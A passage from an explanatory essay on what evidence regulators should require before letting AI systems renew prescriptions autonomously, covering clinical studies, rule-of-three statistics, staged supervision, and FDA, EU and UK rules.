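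In practice, doctors would probably do better on the escalated cases, because they would review 561 requests instead of 10,000 and nearly half would be hazards. The new arrangement is safer than doctors alone if doctors miss fewer than 30 of the 270 escalated hazards (about 11%). If it lets through 50 dangerous renewals in all, a regulator could reasonably approve it, since rejecting it would keep the current system, which lets through 60.

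### What studies in live clinics have measured

Evaluations of AI advice in Kenyan primary care reached different conclusions depending on the measure used. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from 16 clinics. The AI's advice matched local guidelines in 1,455 records, or 99%, but the physicians found an actively harmful recommendation in 115, or 7.8%. Only 14 records departed from the guidelines, so at least 101 of the harmful recommendations were in records counted as matching them. Clinicians' final notes included 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations.

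*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI tool across about 40,000 visits to clinics run by the Kenyan company Penda Health. Those with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This is better evidence of safety than agreement with experts, but it doesn't show that patients recovered more often.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then measured recovery in a randomised trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without a similar tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45%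 lower to 8% higher. Reviewers more often rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. The AI group therefore had better records but no detectable improvement in patients' health, though a modest benefit remains possible.

The researchers call the AI safe in the trial's abstract, but in the discussion they warn that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety. The upper limit of 8% would have met a 20% margin like MASAI's, but they had not set a margin in advance, and one chosen after the results are known can be picked so that the study meets it.

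Abaluck and colleagues' Nigerian study shows how much reviewers can miss when they have only the notes. Health workers wrote a plan for each patient and could revise it after reading an AI's comments. A physician then examined and treated the patient, and later rated both plans without being told which was which. The health workers said the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

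Three academic doctors rated the plans for 59 of these patients from the written records and test results. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the AI's comments lowered this by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met these patients saw a drop of only four points, which again could be due to chance. The academic doctors may have been right, since they were more highly trained and gave more weight to treating high blood pressure. But an evaluator who had only the academic doctors' ratings would have been far more confident in the AI.

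A Spanish trial came closest to letting an AI decide alone. Elías-Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, applied two methods to the mammograms of 31,301 women. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, the AI cleared low-risk mammograms by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI method cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. However, it recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, an increase that failed the non-inferiority test. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the recall rates as 4.8% for standard reading and 5.5% for the AI method, but mistakenly calls this result non-inferior.

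These rates mean about seven more recalls for each extra cancer found, which many women might accept. Recalls and cancer detection rose with ordinary digital mammography but stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image. The AI could miss some cancers while helping radiologists find more in other mammograms, so higher overall detection doesn't rule out false clears. A regulator would therefore also want to know how many cancers were among the mammograms that the AI cleared alone.

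### Cost, delay and the standard for doctors

Developers can object that these studies are expensive. If two physicians review 1,000 cases and each spends 20 minutes per case, the panel needs about 670 hours and costs roughly $133,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. For a company expecting 100,000 renewals, that is $1.33 per renewal. A small start-up might struggle to pay this in advance, so a regulator could build one hazard-rich set of cases for all applicants. Randomised trials cost much more. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials to learn how a model behaves before anyone pays for a randomised one.

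Delay is a more serious problem, because patients may go without a useful service while researchers wait for outcomes. MASAI began enrolling women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026, by which time the AI it tested was old. The Kenyan trial was faster, enrolling its patients in under three months and following each for two weeks. For prescription renewals, a silent trial could measure error rates before the AI acts, and a limited launch could begin while researchers collect longer-term outcomes. After a software update, the developer could rerun the hazard-rich test without repeating the whole programme.

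Some outcomes are too rare to measure in a practical trial. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients. Regulators can count dangerous decisions instead, since these are much more common than the deaths they cause. However, the Kenyan trial suggests that reducing documented errors may not improve patients' health. The link to harm is more direct for some prescription errors, such as renewing a blood thinner for a patient who is bleeding. For rarer harms, regulators would have to combine reports from many companies after launch.

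Supporters of AI also complain that critics demand a standard no doctor meets. A requirement of zero missed hazards would indeed exclude every doctor, and regulators can avoid this by measuring human error on the same cases. They still have reason to be somewhat stricter with software, because a fault in one widely used system can affect every patient with the same condition before anyone notices, while individual doctors' errors affect different patients. Regulators can account for this by setting a narrower margin and limiting how many patients the AI serves at first.

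### What agreement is still good for

An agreement rate is cheap enough to use as a first screen. If an AI disagrees with doctors on a third of ordinary renewals, its developer should find out why before paying for a panel.

Agreement can also help detect changes after launch. If it falls from 97% to 93% in a month, the cause may be a software update, a different mix of patients or a new reviewer, and someone should investigate. A steady rate is weaker evidence that nothing has changed. If hazards make up 3% of cases, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 60% would quadruple the number of missed hazards but lower agreement by only 0.9 percentage points. Regular tests on hidden hazard cases would reveal that failure much sooner.

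## How much evidence to require, and what current rules ask for

Suppose doctors check an AI's first 250 prescription renewals and find no harmful decisions. The AI may be safe, or its harmful decisions may be too rare to show up in 250 cases. A regulator can calculate the highest rate of harm consistent with that record.

### The rule of three

If the AI makes a harmful decision with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance that n cases contain no harmful decision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The regulator looks for the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

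(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record of n cases would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is an upper limit with 95% confidence.

After 250 cases with no harmful decisions, the upper limit on the rate of harmful decisions is 1.2%, or 12 per 1,000. After 1,000 such cases, it is 0.3%. Showing that an AI makes fewer than one harmful decision in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases with none. Utah's pilot completed fewer than 600 renewals in its first nine months, and at that pace it would need more than 37 years to reach 30,000.

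If reviewers find one harmful decision, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and if they find two, it rises to 6.3/n. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful decision. If they notice only half, the limit after 250 cases with no harmful decisions found doubles to 2.4%. Repeated cases from the same patient also weaken the evidence, because an AI that handles a patient correctly once will probably do so again next month. The FDA's 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests assumes that no patient contributes more than one sample.

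### Counting hazard cases instead of requests

If 3% of requests are hazard cases, 250 requests contain about eight. Suppose the AI catches all eight. The 3/n approximation is too rough for so few cases, but the exact formula gives an upper limit on the miss rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31%. An AI that misses nearly a third of all hazards could therefore have a perfect record after 250 requests. The other 242 requests were routine, so they don't test whether the AI recognises danger.

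The next table gives the number of hazard cases an AI must catch, without missing any, to show that its miss rate is below a given level.

| Miss rate to rule out | Hazard cases, all caught | Ordinary requests that contain this many |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 970 |
| 5% | 59 | about 1,970 |
| 1% | 299 | about 9,970 |

A hazard-rich test set saves most of this work, because a panel can label 59 hazards far faster than it can search 1,970 requests for them.

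Small tests with no room for error often reject good systems. An AI that misses 2% of hazards has only a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row. With a set of 500 hazard cases, a regulator could allow up to 16 misses and still be confident that the true miss rate is below 5%. The same AI would pass that test about 97% of the time.

Repeated attempts cause the opposite problem. An AI that misses 10% of hazards has about a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row. If its developer can try ten times with fresh cases and report only the best result, the chance rises to 38%. The regulator should therefore register each attempt before it begins and count all of them.

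### What a monthly sample can miss

Once an AI works alone, regulators often rely on doctors to review a sample of its decisions. Suppose 0.5% of decisions are harmful and doctors review 100 a month. The chance that a month's sample contains no harmful decision is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%. If the rate of harm doubles to 1%, that chance is still 37%.

If one in 200 of an AI's decisions is harmful, then by the rule of three, doctors need to review about 600 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful one. Reviewing that many takes six months. If the AI makes 2,000 decisions a month, it will have made about 60 harmful ones by then.

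Hidden test cases work better. Suppose the regulator sends the AI 50 invented hazard cases a month, and the AI normally misses 10% of them. If the regulator investigates whenever the AI misses ten or more in a month, it would have a false alarm about once every three and a half years. If the miss rate rose to 40%, the regulator would detect the change in the first month more than 99% of the time. The regulator still needs the random sample, because invented cases contain only the hazards that someone thought of.

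### Permission in stages

A regulator can use these calculations to loosen supervision in steps. The thresholds below are one possible set for a prescription AI. They should apply separately to each class of drug, and a regulator could ask for less evidence for vitamins than for blood thinners.

| Stage | Doctors' role | Evidence needed to enter the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy | A completed silent trial; miss rate shown to be below 10% |
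| 2 | Review each renewal within a day of the AI issuing it | Miss rate shown to be below 5%; no severe error in 1,000 renewals |
| 3 | Review a random sample | No severe error in 3,000 renewals; follow-up of patients shows no excess harm |

Severe errors here include those that doctors stopped in time. The counts should come from a blinded panel like the one described earlier.

When review moves from before the decision to after it, a doctor can still correct a mistake, but the patient may already have taken the drug. This is tolerable if a day or two of the wrong drug does little harm, but not if the drug is a blood thinner and the patient is bleeding. Some drugs might therefore never leave stage one.

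Moving from full review to reviewing a sample is a bigger step because nobody will see most of the AI's later mistakes. 3,000 renewals without a severe error show only that such errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000 renewals. At a rate of one in 1,000, an AI that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year would make 100 severe errors a year. A regulator who finds this unacceptable can cap the number of patients until more evidence comes in.

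The developer and regulator should also agree in advance on what sends the system back to full review. Reasonable triggers include too many misses on the hidden hazard cases, a sudden change in the share of requests escalated, and a new type of patient or drug. A rule that any severe error stops the system would work in a small pilot but not at scale. If the regulator accepts one severe error in 10,000 decisions, a system that makes 100,000 decisions a year will have about ten, and each would stop it. Four or more in one month is a better trigger, because at the accepted rate that would happen only about 1% of the time. Someone should still investigate every severe error.

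A new version of the model needs its own evidence. The FDA's 2007 guidance recommends studying the final version of a device, used according to its final instructions. For software that changes every few months, a developer could first test the new version on fresh hazard cases, then run it silently beside the old one. If the two versions decide differently on 100 of 5,000 requests, and a panel finds the new one right in 60 and the old one right in 40, the new version made 20 fewer errors.

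The panel can review only the disagreements, because the two versions made the same decision on the other 4,900 requests and those can't affect the difference between their error counts. But the panel also has to check what kinds of errors changed. If the new version corrected 60 needless holds but missed 40 hazards that the old version caught, it is more dangerous and should go back to an earlier stage, even though it is more accurate.

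### The FDA's guidance on diagnostic tests

The FDA's 2007 guidance contains the clearest official warnings about agreement rates. It is not legally binding and covers tests with two possible results, such as positive or negative. When no reference standard exists and nobody can construct one, the FDA recommends that test makers report two figures. Positive percent agreement is the share of the comparison method's positive results that the new test also calls positive. Negative percent agreement is the equivalent for negative results. The formulas are the same as for sensitivity and specificity, but the names differ because the comparison method may be wrong.

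In one example from the FDA's guidance, two tests each agree with the comparison method on 552 of 572 people (96.5%), but one matches 40 of 59 positive results and the other matches 40 of 41. The FDA therefore "discourages the stand-alone use of measures of overall agreement", including Cohen's kappa.

Even positive and negative percent agreement depend on the base rate if the comparison method makes mistakes. In another example, the number of people without the disease quadruples while both methods perform as before. Overall agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5%, but positive percent agreement falls from 90.9% to 76.8% because the comparison method now produces more false positives, and the new test is correctly negative for most of them.

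In the same data, rechecking only the disagreements, a practice called discrepant resolution, would raise the apparent agreement rate from 95.9% to 99.5%, even though the two methods had agreed on a wrong answer for seven people. The FDA wants makers to check at least some of the agreed cases against a reference standard as well, so that they can estimate accuracy properly.

An overall agreement rate would not satisfy this guidance. The two separate rates could satisfy it only where no reference standard is possible, and only if the maker also published the two-by-two table and 95% confidence intervals. Utah's results from May work out to roughly 75% agreement on requests the first physician would have held and 88% on those the physician would have renewed, both well below the 97% that Doctronic advertises. A blinded panel with full medical records could probably serve as a reference standard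 for renewals, and the FDA's approach would then call for sensitivity and specificity.

### Decision-support software and AI prescribing

The FDA can demand evidence only for software that counts as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some programs that advise clinicians. One condition is that the software lets a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on them (quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

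On January 6, 2026, the FDA loosened its interpretation of the exemption. Goodman and Morgan expected the change to let many generative AI tools, including tools that suggest diagnoses, reach clinics without FDA review. On January 7, the agency also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Deregulation on the Menu* (2026). Developers of exempt software don't have to show the FDA any evidence, even of agreement with experts. The condition also concerns what the software is meant to do, so meeting it doesn't establish whether busy doctors actually review the basis for the software's advice.

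An AI that renews prescriptions by itself appears to fall outside the exemption, because no professional reviews each recommendation. FDA's web page for the new guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), states that the agency's device policies still cover software for patients if it meets the definition of a device. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) argues that Doctronic's system meets that definition. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence and Drug Prescribing* (2026) quotes a New England Journal of Medicine article that reached much the same conclusion.

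Utah and Doctronic argue that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) defends the FDA's inaction with the same argument. The argument has some basis in law, because the FDA regulates devices and the states regulate clinicians. Nobody wrote either set of rules for software that does a clinician's job.

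The FDA has not publicly intervened in AI prescribing in Utah, so it has not publicly required evidence of any kind, including an agreement rate. In July, a spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, and Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA may eventually ask for more evidence. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is not guidance and doesn't change policy. The comment period closed in October, and Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical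 Devices* (2026) says formal policy could take months or years.

Under the paper's proposal, a device's risk would depend on how independently it acts and how serious its mistakes could be. Developers would then test the device in two steps, which Lenz (2026) describes in *Regulating a Moving Target* as benchmark tests of knowledge and safety, followed by confirmation with real or simulated patients. The second step could include running the AI silently or having clinicians judge its answers. The FDA has not specified how many cases such studies would need.

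The FDA has also left open what to compare the AI with. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two options, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". If the comparison is with a panel, a developer could try to submit an overall agreement rate, unless the FDA also asks for results on hazard cases. If it is with a median clinician, agreement can't show which performs better, because an AI that outperforms the clinician has to disagree with some of the clinician's decisions.

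The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after launch, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). This could get useful tools to patients sooner. But one proposed form of monitoring has clinicians review samples of the AI's work, and a sample of 100 a month would often miss a serious problem. Lenz adds that the agency has offered this trade before but been reluctant to make it in practice.

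### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state in the instructions the level of accuracy and the metrics they used. Other articles require them to test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and to design it so that the people overseeing it can stay alert to automation bias.

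The Act doesn't specify which accuracy metric to use, so a developer could declare an agreement rate. The developer would then have to argue that this metric suited the system's purpose, which would be difficult for an AI that acts alone on rare hazards. Agreement alone therefore probably wouldn't be enough, but the Act doesn't rule it out as clearly as the FDA's 2007 guidance does. Technical standards are supposed to provide the details.

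The EU postponed the high-risk rules mainly because those standards are late. The amendments were in force by July 29, 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement have until December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, and that AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. Until then, medical AI still has to meet the EU's medical device rules, which require clinical evidence.

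### The UK regulator

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software under device rules from 2002, which require a clinical evaluation and a judgement that the benefits to patients outweigh the risks. An agreement rate could support such an evaluation but not replace it, because it does not measure how much harm the errors do. However, makers can certify devices in the lowest risk class themselves, and much software has qualified for that class. In those cases, no outside body has to check the evidence before launch.

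The MHRA has been working on new rules for several years. In 2024 it opened the AI Airlock, a programme where developers and the regulator test products together to learn what evidence is needed. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in health care. British law also reserves prescribing to listed professions, which would be a more basic obstacle for an AI that renews prescriptions on its own.

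### Licences, device approval and state pilots

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) think the device rules are the wrong model for generative AI. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, they propose licensing such systems much as clinicians are licensed. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks such as reading one kind of scan. A system that takes histories, interprets tests and adjusts drugs does too many different things to fit one narrow claim.

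A blog post from Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the proposal. An AI would first pass tests in each skill it needs, then work under supervision in approved health systems, like a doctor in residency. Its licence would list what it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. The AI would retake updated tests every year, and a board could put it on probation or revoke its licence. Supervising clinicians and hospitals would be liable for higher-risk work, and developers would take on liability as the AI gained autonomy in lower-risk work.

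This is the best of the three models for supervision after launch, because the regulator can limit, retest and suspend a system without starting again. It also addresses the complaint that in Utah nobody is clearly responsible for mistakes. However, the editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* predicts that deciding who is responsible will be difficult and that regulators may not have enough expertise.

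The analogy with doctors has a weakness. Examiners can test a small part of what a doctor knows because people who pass usually have related skills the exam didn't cover. An AI may answer the exam perfectly and then fail on a patient who describes the same illness in different words. Bressman agrees that passing a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark. If examiners mark answers against what most doctors do, the exam score also only measures agreement.

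Device approval works best when the task is narrow and someone has measured outcomes. The startup UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared its software for managing insulin in type 2 diabetes. Patients talk to a language model, but a doctor sets the treatment plan and the software adjusts doses only within it. Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) cites a clinical trial in which patients using the software reached the right dose sooner and controlled their blood sugar better than those under standard care. These results are much stronger evidence than agreement with doctors. The spokesperson who said a month later that the FDA had authorised no chatbots presumably did not count UpDoc because its language model doesn't decide the dose.

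A general "AI doctor" would be harder to approve this way, since each task and type of patient would need its own evidence. But a developer can narrow the task, as UpDoc did. Renewing nine classes of drugs under fixed rules is arguably narrow enough, which weakens the case for treating Doctronic as a practitioner.

State test programmes can move faster than either of the other models and collect evidence from real patients. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, points out that many patients struggle to see a doctor to renew a prescription, that doctors handle emailed renewal requests unpaid, and that many long-term prescriptions rarely change. Utah has also corrected its pilot quickly. Perrone reports that by July it had removed several medicines from the list after safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats. A federal agency might have taken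 years to write a rule about that drug.

If each state sets its own standard, companies can start where it is lowest. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed licensing AI medical services. Bressman also proposes licensing, but he wants common national tests before any state lets an AI practise. Without them, a company can cite the same agreement rate in one state after another, and each new pilot may start with little more evidence than the last.

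The three models can be combined. Bressman and colleagues would keep the FDA in charge of testing before launch, use selected health systems for supervised trials and leave discipline to state medical boards. The FDA could hold the hidden hazard cases, so that developers would not face 50 different tests, and the states could run small pilots that follow patients' outcomes. Congress may have to decide who has authority. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI prescribe with a state's approval, but it was still in committee in April 2026. In late October, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a senator released a draft bill that would give the FDA new powers over AI.
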